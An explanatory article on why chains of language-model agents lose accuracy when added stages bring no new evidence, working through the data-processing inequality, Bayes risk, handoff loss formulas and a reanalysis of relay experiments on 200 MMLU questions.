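# Why chains of language-model agents lose accuracy when added stages bring no new information

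## What a relay chain is and what processing cannot add

A relay chain is a series of language-model agents in which each agent works on a message from the agent before it and passes on a message of its own. Each agent's turn is a stage, and each transfer of a message between stages is a handoff, so a chain of five agents has five stages and four handoffs. Relay chains are one kind of multi-agent system, in which several agents divide up a task. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) lists supply-chain optimisation, software development and travel planning among the uses of such systems. Builders add stages hoping to improve the final answer. When no stage brings in new evidence, information theory limits what the extra stages can achieve, and in several experiments they made the answers worse.

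A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that repeatedly reason, plan and act, and that adapt to feedback from their surroundings or their tools. An action might be searching the web or running code. Many stages in relay chains fall well short of this definition. Often a stage is a single call to a model with a fixed instruction.

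According to Kim and colleagues, people usually use several agents because they can split a task into parts, explore several paths at once and verify each other's work. In *Building effective agents*, Willison summarises an Anthropic guide that describes five standard patterns. In prompt chaining, for example, one call writes a document and the next might translate it. In another pattern, an orchestrator hands out work and combines the results, and in a third, one model checks what another has written. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a typical serial system in which a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, workers take the steps in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer.

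Agents with these job titles often differ only in their instructions. The planner, the critic and the reviewer can all run on the same model with different prompts, and they tend to work from the same documents, because those are what the user supplied. A chain's shared evidence is the question, documents and instructions that it starts with and that no stage adds to. A human reviewer may catch a mistake because she remembers something the author never knew. A reviewer built from the same model and the same evidence lacks that advantage, though it may still catch an error of calculation.

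### What a later agent can read

In the most restrictive design, a later agent sees only the message passed to it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of what agents lose when they hand over work, has an intermediate agent summarise an earlier exchange, for example, and the next agent reads only the summary. If the summary omits a fact, the next agent has no transcript to check. Builders do not always choose this design deliberately, since a limit on how much text a model may read, or a boundary between roles, can mean that only a single message is passed on.

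The alternative is source access, where a later agent reads the original question or records as well as the message. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of source access in a four-stage pipeline for mathematics problems. They ran two versions with the same model, stage instructions and cap on output length. Each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output in one version, and also saw the original problem in the other. On 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% in the message-only version and 55.5% in the version with source access. A single call to the same model, without the pipeline, solved 79.5%.

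To test whether longer input helped for some reason unrelated to its content, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on a second benchmark, GSM-Hard. They blanked out all but at most one word of the problem while keeping its layout and word count. Accuracy fell by between half a point and one point on the three models tested, so the later stages had been missing the content of the problem.

A chain can also receive a new outside signal, which is evidence about the answer that enters at some stage from outside the chain, such as a lookup or a test result. Ao and colleagues give an example from scheduling. A critic can notice, without opening another record, that a proposed schedule exceeds capacity. A specialist can look up a service provider that the reports omitted, which makes a new assignment possible. Both may improve the plan, but only the specialist has added evidence. A second opinion from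 a model that reads the same question is not a new outside signal either.

### Measuring what a message tells

Suppose each question on an exam has four options, A to D, and each letter is the right answer equally often. Before reading a question, a test-taker should give each letter a probability of 25%. After reading it, she might give B 70% and the others 10% each. These revised probabilities are her posterior, meaning the probabilities of the possible answers given what she has seen. Every stage in a chain also has a posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given that stage's information, whether or not the model at that stage reasons that well.

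Mutual information measures how much the evidence narrows down the answer on average. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer Y with possible values y, the entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Four equally likely options give 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. The posterior of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. The mutual information between the answer and the evidence E is the average reduction:

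I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E),

where H(Y | E) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once E is known. If every question on the exam left a posterior of that shape, with the favoured letter varying evenly, the questions would carry about 0.64 bits about their answers. A question that settled the matter would carry the full 2 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two things are independent, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out.

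### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the right answer, E the shared evidence and M the message that an agent writes after reading E. The three form a chain, Y → E → M, if the message depends on the answer only through the evidence. Course notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, describe this condition as sampling each variable using only the one before it. The agent may reason at any length and choose its words partly at random, but it has no source of information about the answer other than E. Therefore I(Y; M | E) = 0, which means that the message adds no information about the answer for someone who already has the evidence.

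The data-processing inequality is the theorem that, under this condition,

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; E).

The proof takes a few lines, and lecture notes from UMass give it in this form. It rests on the chain rule for mutual information: what two things together tell about Y equals what one of them tells, plus what the other adds once the first is known. The rule works in either order, so

I(Y; E, M) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; M | E)

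I(Y; E, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; E | M).

The left-hand sides are the same, and the term I(Y; M | E) is zero because of the chain condition. That leaves

I(Y; E) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; E | M).

The last term cannot be negative because it is an average of quantities that are each at least zero, as shown in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc). So I(Y; M) cannot exceed I(Y; E), which is the theorem. The next agent's message depends on the answer only through M, so the same argument applies at the next handoff. Information about the answer can therefore only stay the same or decrease along the chain.

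The proof also identifies the loss as I(Y; E | M), which is how much more a reader who already had the message could learn about the answer from the original evidence. The loss is zero when the message is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the evidence that bears on the answer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that Ao and colleagues' measure of communication loss takes exactly this form when a forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The paper also stresses that the measure assumes an ideal decision maker, and it defines its own "handoff tax" using the success rate of the agent actually running.

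If the next agent can also read the starting evidence E, the simple chain no longer holds, because M is not the agent's only link to the answer. An agent that holds both E and M has I(Y; E, M), which equals I(Y; E) by the first expansion. Rereading E therefore restores all the information about Y that the message lost, but adds nothing beyond it. A new outside signal S also breaks the chain, and it can add information. An agent that holds M and S has I(Y; M, S) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; S | M), which can exceed I(Y; E) if S is informative enough.

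The theorem concerns the information in a text, not how easily a model can use it. Tran and Kiela make this point about long or noisy inputs. If a model effectively takes in only a degraded version of its context, the inequality still guarantees that the full context is at least as informative as any message made from it, but it gives no such guarantee for the degraded version. A clean summary may then be more useful to the model than the original. This is the best theoretical case for adding a stage that brings no new evidence, and it depends on the model being unable to make full use of its context.

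### A note that drops the options

One agent reads the exam question "Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Earth" and writes a note. A second agent must name a letter from the note alone. For each style of note, the table gives the posterior of an ideal reader who knows basic astronomy, and the information that style would carry if the first agent used it for every question.

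| Note | Posterior for A, B, C, D | Information about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| "A question about the planets and their years." | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 bits |
| "Which planet has the shortest year?" | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 bits |
| "The answer is A or B." | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit |
| "Shortest year: A Venus, B Mercury, C Mars, D Earth." | 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 bits |

The opening note is accurate and would look sensible in a log, but it is useless for the task. An agent reading it can't even tell whether the question was about the shortest year or the longest. A later agent could expand the note into a page of correct astronomy and still have only a one-in-four chance of answering correctly.

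When the note keeps the wording but drops the options, a later agent can still draw on its trained knowledge. Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every stage can use them, so the fifth agent can recall as well as the first that Mercury has the shortest year. But the weights are the same whichever question comes in, so the agent cannot use them to work out that Mercury was option B. Trained knowledge helps with a question only if the message still contains the question, or enough of it. If it does, a later stage may well correct an earlier one's mistake by making better use of evidence that was there all along.

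Less obvious omissions can also lower accuracy. Bu and colleagues told a stage in a three-stage pipeline to list the quantities in a mathematics problem and what the problem asked for. That summary leaves out how the quantities relate. With that instruction, gemma-3-12B scored 36.5 points lower on MATH-500 than when its later stages could also see the problem. When the researchers asked the stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well, the gap shrank to 7.0 points. It shrank for all nine models they tested on that benchmark.

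### Multiple-choice tests and the puzzle

Multiple-choice benchmarks suit this kind of study because they are easy to mark and the average score from random guessing is known, which is 25% with four options. The best-known example is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure the knowledge that models acquire in training. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% at the time, people without special expertise scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Current models do far better than GPT-3. If a single agent scores highly, the model has the knowledge, so a later collapse towards 25% in a relay chain suggests that the chain has lost the question or stopped using it.

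In an experiment by Ao and colleagues, accuracy collapsed from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, about the level of guessing. Yet in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs of twelve invented facts through six handoffs with a strong model, and at least 97.3% of the facts could still be read from the final message in every format tried. In both experiments, the later agents had only the message to work from. Both results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, which rules out a gain in information but does not determine the size of a loss. Zeng argues that chains collapse when their stages transform the content or when the model is weak, and that a capable model told to copy faithfully mostly does so. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks and instructions, so comparing them is not enough to establish the cause.

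## The limit on accuracy and how losses add up along a chain

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a relay chain can pass on, but the chain's builders usually want to know how often its answers will be right. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues linked information to accuracy by treating a chain as a decision problem. Their model covers any network of agents where messages only travel forwards, and a relay chain is the simplest such network.

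### The decision model

Each case has a right answer Y and some evidence E about it. Each agent reads the evidence, earlier messages or both, depending on the design, and then writes a message. As in the data-processing inequality, any random choices an agent makes can depend on the right answer only through the evidence. The last agent takes an action A, such as choosing a letter on a multiple-choice exam, and a loss ℓ(A, Y) measures how bad that action is. For such an exam, the natural loss is 0 for the right letter and 1 for any other, so the average loss is the error rate.

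The yardstick is the minimum risk, also called Bayes risk: the lowest expected loss that any decision rule could reach with the information at hand. For information H it is

V(H) = 𝔼[ minₐ 𝔼[ℓ(a, Y) | H] ],

where 𝔼 stands for an average. An ideal decision maker works out her posterior from H and takes the action with the lowest expected loss, and V(H) is what she loses on average. On the exam, she names the letter with the highest posterior probability. If her posterior is 70% for B and 10% for each other letter, she names B and is wrong 30% of the time.

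### Why a network cannot beat one ideal reader

By Proposition 6 in the March version, every such network has an expected loss of at least V(E), the minimum risk for someone who sees the same evidence.

To prove it, take the agents in order. The first agent's message depends only on the evidence and on chance. The second agent's message depends on the evidence, the first message and chance, which again comes down to the evidence and chance. Carrying on to the end, the final action A also depends on nothing else. So once the evidence has some fixed value e, the action tells nothing more about Y, and the network's expected loss is a weighted average over the actions it might take:

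𝔼[ℓ(A, Y) | E = e] = Σ P(A = a | E = e) · 𝔼[ℓ(a, Y) | E = e].

A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, which here is the ideal decision maker's loss. Averaging over all values of the evidence gives 𝔼[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(E).

When the posterior is 70% for B and 10% for each of the other three letters, a network that answers B four times out of five and otherwise picks evenly among the other letters is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The highest possible probability is 0.70, and only a network that always answers B reaches it.

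The proof holds for any number of agents, whatever their roles and however long they deliberate. It also covers a debate of several rounds if each turn counts as a separate agent. If some agents receive their own outside signals, the proof still holds with those signals included in E, but the ideal decision maker must then see them too.

Others have reached the same result with slightly different arguments. Tran and Kiela point out that an agent with the full context could privately write the message that a pipeline would have passed on, then apply the pipeline's decision rule to it. Such an agent can always match the pipeline, so its best achievable error is no higher. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove that a central decision rule with access to every agent's output does at least as well as any rule that sees only a processed version.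 They call this a sanity check and don't recommend centralising everything, because a real model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and people build hierarchies of agents partly to get round that limit. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for Tran and Kiela's bound to hold in practice: both systems must use the same number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces), and the single agent's reasoning must not get worse as its context grows.

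### A network as a way of compressing evidence

Theorem 7 covers the case where all agents work from the shared evidence alone. The last agent sees a final message M, which can take at most k values, and log k is the communication budget. An encoder is a single rule, possibly randomized, that turns evidence into a message. According to the theorem, the lowest expected loss any network can reach within the budget equals the lowest V(M) any single encoder can reach within it.

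The proof has two parts. First, no network beats the best encoder. For any body of evidence, a network produces each possible final message with some probability. These probabilities define an encoder, and replacing the network's last agent with an ideal one cannot raise the loss. Second, a chain of two agents can come as close as desired to the best encoder's result, with one agent encoding the evidence and the other making the best use of the message. So if the reader is ideal and the final message has the same budget, a chain of twenty agents has no advantage over a well-designed chain of two.

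The message budget rarely reduces the accuracy of a chain that communicates in prose. An encoder that has already worked out the best answer to a four-option question needs only 2 bits to send its letter, and a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 1,660 bits. When such a chain loses the answer, it is probably because its agents filled their messages with other content.

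Ao and colleagues conclude that a fair test of a multi-agent architecture would give it and the system it is compared with the same outside signals and the same capacity in the final message. Without those controls, a gain may come from extra information. Researchers often credit better coordination when a multi-agent system wins, even though it also had a search tool, more retrieved text or a longer shared transcript.

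The reduction to one encoder fails when agents hold different private evidence, because no agent then sees everything an encoder would need. Ao and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to shared evidence.

### What a lossy message costs

An error rate reflects only which letter the last agent chose. To measure everything a message loses, Theorem 8 instead uses a forecast, in which the last agent gives a probability for each option. A scoring rule s(q, y) sets the penalty for forecast q when the right answer is y. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true posterior.

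Write π_E for the posterior of an ideal reader of the evidence and π_M for that of an ideal reader of the message. Under a proper rule, each reports her own posterior, so the loss from communication is

V(M; s) − V(E; s) = 𝔼[s(π_M, Y)] − 𝔼[s(π_E, Y)].

Now fix both the evidence and the message. The probabilities for Y are still those in π_E, because the message adds nothing for someone who has the evidence. The expected difference between the two penalties in that case is

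D(π_E, π_M) = Σ π_E(y) · [s(π_M, y) − s(π_E, y)].

This is the extra penalty for forecasting π_M when the true probabilities are π_E, and it cannot be negative under a proper rule. Averaging over all cases gives the theorem:

V(M; s) − V(E; s) = 𝔼[D(π_E, π_M)] ≥ 0.

Ao and colleagues call this average the expected posterior distortion. If the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the true posterior minimizes the expected penalty, the loss is zero exactly when the message leaves every posterior unchanged.

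Two common scoring rules turn the formula into familiar quantities. Log loss charges −log q(y), so a forecaster who gave the right answer a tiny probability pays heavily. The distortion becomes

D(π_E, π_M) = Σ π_E(y) log [π_E(y) / π_M(y)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Its average is I(Y; E | M), the same term that appeared as the loss in the proof of the data-processing inequality. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, counting the right option as 1 and the others as 0. A forecaster with true probabilities p who reports q expects a penalty of 1 − 2Σp(y)q(y) + Σq(y)². Subtracting the same expression with q equal to p leaves

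D(π_E, π_M) = Σ [π_E(y) − π_M(y)]²,

the squared distance between the two posteriors.

On the exam with posteriors of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, a reader whose note mentions only the topic is back to 25% for each letter. The log loss increases by 0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.10/0.25), or about 0.64 bits, which is all the information there was. The Brier loss increases by 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27.

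A message can lose a lot of information even when everything in it is accurate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each connector is equally likely to be either of two types, both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match whatever they have seen. Someone who reads only these reports has to guess whether the connectors match, although knowing both types would settle it, so the reports lose one full bit of information.

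Chu and Shen also tested the log-loss formula on language models. They built a task in which two agents each saw a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. The code bits were informative only when combined. Chu and Shen varied how much information was lost when the agents reported probabilities instead of what they had seen. Across nine settings, the extra log loss with Qwen3.5-27B was within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the calculated value. A fixed formula combined the agents' probabilities, so the close match mostly shows that the model estimated its own probabilities well and read the complete evidence correctly when given it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made more errors at both, and its results deviated further from the calculation.

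### Adding up the losses

In a chain, the same reasoning applies to every handoff. Let M₀ be the starting evidence and M₁ to M_L the messages that follow. The total loss is V(M_L) − V(M₀), which splits into the increase at the first handoff, the increase at the next, and so on. Under log loss,

V(M_L) − V(M₀) = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L).

Every term is zero or positive, so a later handoff cannot undo the loss from an earlier one. Loss measured by the Brier score splits the same way, with the average squared distance between successive posteriors replacing each information term.

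The notes on the planet question show how the losses add up. The first agent passes on the exam question's topic and all four options, which loses nothing. The second writes only that the answer is A or B, which loses 1 bit. The third writes only that the question was about planets, which loses the remaining bit. The losses of 0, 1 and 1 add up to the 2 bits that the question carried.

Ao and colleagues point out that a stage adds no loss if it preserves the posterior, however long the chain is, and that a single bad summary can lose almost everything even in a short chain. They therefore object to judging designs by the number of roles, rounds or words.

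Losses are harder to spot when each stage has its own subtask. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, define the loss at a handoff by what the next agent needs for its own subtask. They note that a message can be complete by this definition and still omit something that a later agent needs. For instance, an agent booking hotels may need only the cities and dates, while an agent that checks the budget at the end also needs the fares. A handoff to the hotel agent that left out the fares would show no loss, and the omission would cause trouble only two stages later. To find the loss for the final answer, each handoff has to be measured by what the final answer needs.

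### A rate of decline

The sum accounts for losses but doesn't predict their size. Predicting that requires an assumption about how handoffs go wrong. Liu and colleagues use a very simple model in which each question has two possible answers and every handoff flips the current answer with a fixed probability ε. They measure performance by the bias μ, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Accuracy is then (1 + μ)/2, so a bias of zero is equivalent to guessing.

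After one handoff, the bias is

(1 − ε)μ − εμ = (1 − 2ε)μ,

since unflipped answers keep their bias and flipped answers reverse it. The multiplier γ = 1 − 2ε is the fidelity factor. If the factor is the same at every handoff, flips are independent and no new evidence comes in, the bias after n handoffs is γⁿμ₀, where μ₀ is the bias at the start. Liu and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 8.

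An agent with 90% accuracy has a bias of 0.8. If each handoff has a 5% chance of flipping the answer, it multiplies the bias by a fidelity factor of 0.9. After five handoffs the bias is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47, and accuracy is about 74%.

The model extends easily to four options. Let each handoff keep the current letter with probability γ and otherwise replace it with one of the four letters at random. If accuracy before the handoff is a, it is γa + (1 − γ)/4 afterwards. Subtracting 1/4 from both sides shows that each handoff multiplies the excess over guessing by γ, so after n handoffs

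aₙ = 1/4 + (a₀ − 1/4)γⁿ.

The table shows accuracy in both versions, starting from 90% with a factor of 0.9.

| Handoffs | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 63.9% | 47.7% |

Accuracy falls further with four options because random guessing scores only 25%. In both columns, accuracy drops most at the early handoffs, when it is furthest above the guessing rate.

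For numerical estimates, Liu and colleagues assume instead that each handoff adds independent random error with variance σ². The mean squared error after n handoffs is then its starting value plus nσ². If it starts at 0.010 and each handoff adds 0.002, five handoffs double it to 0.020.

One can also run the four-option formula backwards to estimate the factor from measured accuracy:

γ = [(aₙ − 1/4) / (a₀ − 1/4)]^(1/n).

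A chain that falls from 90% to 60% over five handoffs has an average factor of about 0.88. The factors multiply and can differ between handoffs, so chains with similar final accuracy can lose it in different places. Four perfect handoffs and one with a factor of 0.59 also end at 63.4%, like the chain in the table, but the remedy would be quite different. Measuring accuracy after every stage distinguishes these cases. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), which concerns long reasoning by a single model, proposes a similar procedure for two-way decisions: measure the error at each step, compute the bias (one minus twice the error), and fit an exponential curve over the range where the decline looks geometric.

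Liu and colleagues treat the factor as a summary of everything that can go wrong at a handoff, and do not suggest that real messages behave like single bits. They suggest estimating it by having models write known labels into messages of a given length and counting how often readers get the labels wrong. Their simulations used synthetic data that met the model's assumptions, so they do not show whether language models meet them.

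Real chains will probably depart from this formula. A first summary may drop most of the detail and leave a short text that later agents copy easily, so accuracy would fall once and then level off. If agents tend to favour one wrong option, errors will not spread evenly over the letters. The formula also cannot describe a chain that recovers or one that falls below 25%. It is most useful as a baseline for how quickly small, repeated errors could add up.

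### When decline is guaranteed

The general form of this argument is the strong data-processing inequality, which gives each handoff its own coefficient η, no greater than 1, such that

I(Y; M_{k+1}) ≤ η · I(Y; M_k)

for any Y that affects M_{k+1} only through M_k. If η is below 1 and the same at every handoff, at most a fraction ηⁿ of the original information can survive n handoffs.

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives the coefficient for a channel that flips a bit with probability ε as (1 − 2ε)², the square of the fidelity factor. The coefficient is 0.81 in the two-option example, so at most 35% of the information can remain after five handoffs. About 32% actually remains, as the information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17. Information about the answer shrinks faster than the bias, 59% of which remains.

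*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies the same mathematics to factories and to the training of reasoning models, where someone wants to judge an early step from the final result alone. The signal about that step decays exponentially with the number of steps between it and the result. In one example, a semiconductor process has 50 stages and the manufacturer tests 10,000 finished wafers. If each stage retains 85% of the signal, the manufacturer can assess steps up to about 47 stages before the end, so the process needs at least one inspection along the way. If each stage retains 90%, the limit is 72 stages and final testing is enough.

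An exponential decline is only guaranteed when the coefficient is below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a classic result that the coefficient is below 1 for a channel with finitely many inputs and outputs if the channel does not allow error-free communication. Error-free communication is possible if there are two inputs that the receiver can never confuse. A noisy bit has no such pair, but ordinary text has many. For example, almost any competent summariser will keep a question about planets distinct from a question about contract law. A model that samples its words may assign even absurd outputs a tiny probability, so the coefficient could in principle be below 1, but by far too little to matter over five handoffs. Strong data-processing inequalities therefore don't show that relay chains of language models must decay exponentially. Showing that would require evidence about how a particular model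 handles the distinctions that decide the answer.

### Information can fall while accuracy stays

A chain whose agents always pass on the full question loses no information. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if handoffs could carry unlimited text, a multi-agent system could reproduce any single-agent system exactly by forwarding the whole context.

A message can lose information without lowering accuracy. Suppose a question has options A and B, and two kinds of case are equally common. The evidence gives B a probability of 0.9 in one kind and 0.6 in the other. A reader who can tell them apart answers B every time and is right in 75% of cases. If a message merges the two kinds, the reader knows only that the evidence leans towards B. Her posterior for B is then always 0.75, so she still answers B every time and is still right in 75% of cases. Yet the message has lost about 0.09 bits,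 and the Brier loss has risen by 0.045.

Merging cases that call for different answers lowers accuracy. If the evidence in the second kind of case had supported A with probability 0.6, a reader who could tell the cases apart would again be right 75% of the time. After the merger, B has a probability of 0.65, so the reader always answers B and is right 65% of the time.

The lost confidence can still matter if someone has to decide which answers to check. Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy sends a case to a human reviewer exactly when the expected loss from answering automatically exceeds the expected loss from review. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 0.3 errors and leaves no errors in the answer. A reader who can tell the two original kinds of case apart answers those at 0.9 and sends those at 0.6 for review, with an average loss of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.20. After the merger,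 every case has an expected error of 0.25. This is below the 0.3 loss from review, so no cases are reviewed and the average loss rises to 0.25. Measuring only accuracy without review would not reveal the difference.

### Minimum risk and excess risk

Proposition 6 compares a network with an ideal reader, who would be nearly perfect on many benchmarks. A well-posed exam question determines its own answer, so someone with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think would get it right, and V(E) is zero. When a single agent scores 90.7% on MMLU, almost all of its errors come from using the question imperfectly, except where the answer key is wrong. The proposition sets the ceiling near 100%, which leaves room for a second agent to improve on the first.

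The October 2026 revision of Ao and colleagues' paper makes this explicit. It writes the risk of a real planner as

R = V(H) + e(H),

where H is the information available at that point and e(H), which is never negative, is the excess risk: the further loss that arises because the planner does not make the best use of its information. Rechecking a plan against known constraints can reduce e(H). Without a new outside signal, or renewed access to evidence that the chain has dropped, no amount of further thought can reduce V(H).

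In a scheduling example from the revision, two providers must offer the same appointment slot, and the reports narrow the shared slot to h equally likely candidates. A coordinator who makes no further enquiries has at most a 1 in h chance of naming it. Better reasoning can bring a careless coordinator up to that limit, but exceeding it requires a more informative report or another look at the records. Each yes-or-no check of a named slot raises the limit by 1/h until it reaches certainty.

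A chain can lose information and still beat a single agent. For example, suppose an agent answers 90% of four-option questions correctly when an ideal reader would get them all, so its minimum risk is zero and its excess risk is 10%. A stage added in front of it rewrites the questions as tidier notes but omits the options from 4% of them. An ideal reader of those incomplete notes has to guess and is wrong three times out of four, so the minimum risk rises to 3%. If the tidier notes cut the excess risk to 5%, the chain's total risk is 8%, which is lower than the single agent's 10%. If they cut the excess risk only to 8%, the total is 11%, and the added stage makes accuracy worse.

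Both kinds of loss appeared in Chu and Shen's experiments. In one task, one agent knew an order's requirements and another knew a product's specifications. Each agent reported the probability that the two matched, and a formula that combined the reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Both Qwen models gave exactly the right probabilities for their own evidence, so the errors came from the report format, which raised the minimum risk. When a final reader received the agents' underlying facts instead, it was right in all 60 cases.

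In another task, a reader received a message containing a full table of 1,024 binary entries in a compressed code and had to look up one entry. The message left nothing out, so the minimum risk was zero. Qwen3.5-27B was right in 22 of 25 cases with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and in all 25 with up to 32,768. The message stayed the same, so the extra reasoning had removed excess risk. Three errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but the experiment cleanly separates excess risk from minimum risk.

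Whether shorter messages reduce excess risk seems to depend on the model. Yu and colleagues ran agents through a fixed series of subtasks, either with the whole accumulated context visible or with each agent receiving only a compressed message from the one before. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one agent finds an object and another uses it, so the message needs little more than the object's location. Compression raised the success rate there by 19.4 percentage points for the weak model Qwen2.5-7B, 15.7 for GPT-4o-mini and only 2.3 for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. In a travel-planning task, later choices depend on details from the whole itinerary. Compression raised the pass rate on that task's strict constraints by 1.7 and 16.1 points for the two weaker models but lowered it by 23.3 points for the strongest.

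Their explanation is that irrelevant text distracts weaker models, which therefore gain more from a short message, while stronger models can use the full context and have more to lose when details disappear. The results fit this explanation less well on WorkBench, a set of office tasks that require exact identifiers and timestamps. Compression lowered the success rate of all three models there, and GPT-4o-mini lost the most, at 8.6 points. Yu and colleagues classified tasks by how much their messages would need to contain but did not measure the information lost. The agents also made new observations as they worked, so the compressed and uncompressed runs may have ended up with different evidence. The results support the idea of a trade-off between missing information and distraction but do not confirm the formula behind it. How much of a text a limited model can use is a separate problem,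 which matters most when comparing pipelines with single agents.

A lower score at the end of a chain may therefore occur because the messages lost information the last agent needed, or because that agent misused what it received. Giving the same final message to a stronger model, or to the same model with more time to reason, can help distinguish these causes. If accuracy recovers, the message still contained the information. Otherwise, the information was probably lost, though even a stronger model may have missed something.

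## Relays on 200 MMLU questions

Ao and colleagues ran relay chains on exam questions to illustrate their theorems and reported the results in the March 2026 version of their paper. Accuracy fell from 90.7% with one agent to 22.5% with five. Five of the experiment's nine conditions make up the relay study, including the single-agent baseline, and the other four gave agents search or lookup tools.

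The test consisted of 200 four-option questions from MMLU, balanced across science and technology, the humanities, the social sciences and other subjects. Ao and colleagues used two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini. Of the two, only gpt-4.1-mini lets users see the probability of each token it writes.

The single agent received the question and its options, with a prompt to think step by step and finish with one letter. In the chain of three agents, the first agent also received the question and options, but its prompt cast it as a "question analyzer". It had to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering. The second agent received only those paragraphs and had to reason through the choices. The third received only the second agent's text and had to pick a letter. The chains of two and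 five agents followed the same pattern.

Ao and colleagues hid the question from later agents because agents that could reread it might score well without relying on the messages. Hiding it also makes the chain match the theory, where each stage depends on the evidence only through the previous message.

| Agents | Handoffs | Planned runs per question | Accuracy, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 90.7% |
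| 2 | 1 | 10 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 22.5% |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, fared no better, scoring 89.9% on its own but 37.0% in a relay. Both models could answer most of the questions on their own, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low relay scores.

The chain of three scored 2.3 points higher than the chain of two, although Ao and colleagues write in their chart's caption that each additional stage degrades accuracy. The difference is probably noise. It is less than two standard errors even if every run counts as an independent observation, and ten runs on the same question are not independent. In the text, Ao and colleagues call the two results close and emphasize the broader pattern.

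Some runs are also missing. Thirty runs on each of 200 questions should give 6,000, but two entries in the results have only 5,138 and 1,275, the latter about six per question. Random gaps would only widen the margin of error, but if runs dropped out because the agents failed to produce a usable answer, the reported accuracy would be too high.

### The first handoff

Accuracy fell 49.5 points from one agent to two, almost three quarters of the total decline from one agent to five. Other conditions besides the handoff also changed at that step. The single agent had to answer, but the first agent in a chain was forbidden to, and the agent that did answer could not see the question or its options.

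In theory, the first agent could have avoided the loss entirely by passing on the letter of the answer, which takes only 2 bits, but it was instructed not to answer. It could only describe the question, and the prompt had no instruction to include the options.

Such a description can be accurate and still leave out the options, as some of the notes on the planet question did. The second agent then has to reason through choices it has never seen. It might invent options whose letters don't correspond to the real ones. A stronger model can't do much about this, which may be why o4-mini's accuracy collapsed too. A model that more strictly obeys the order not to answer could even do worse, since its analysis would contain fewer hints.

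The four-option formula can test whether the later results look like repetitions of the same loss. It assumes that every handoff multiplies the excess over guessing by a fixed factor γ. From the first drop,

γ = (41.2 − 25) / (90.7 − 25) = 16.2 / 65.7 ≈ 0.247.

With this factor, three agents should score 25 + 65.7 × 0.247² ≈ 29.0%, and five should score 25 + 65.7 × 0.247⁴ ≈ 25.2%. The chain of three scored 14.5 points above its predicted score, far more than noise would explain, and the chain of five scored 2.7 points below its predicted score.

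A different model fits the first three results better. Suppose a quarter of the first agent's notes kept enough information for a reader to do as well as the single agent, and the rest left the reader guessing. Two agents would then score 0.25 × 90.7 + 0.75 × 25, or about 41%. If the second agent passed on everything in the note, three agents would also score about 41%, close to the observed 43.5%. In that case, the relay lost accuracy only when the first agent wrote its note.

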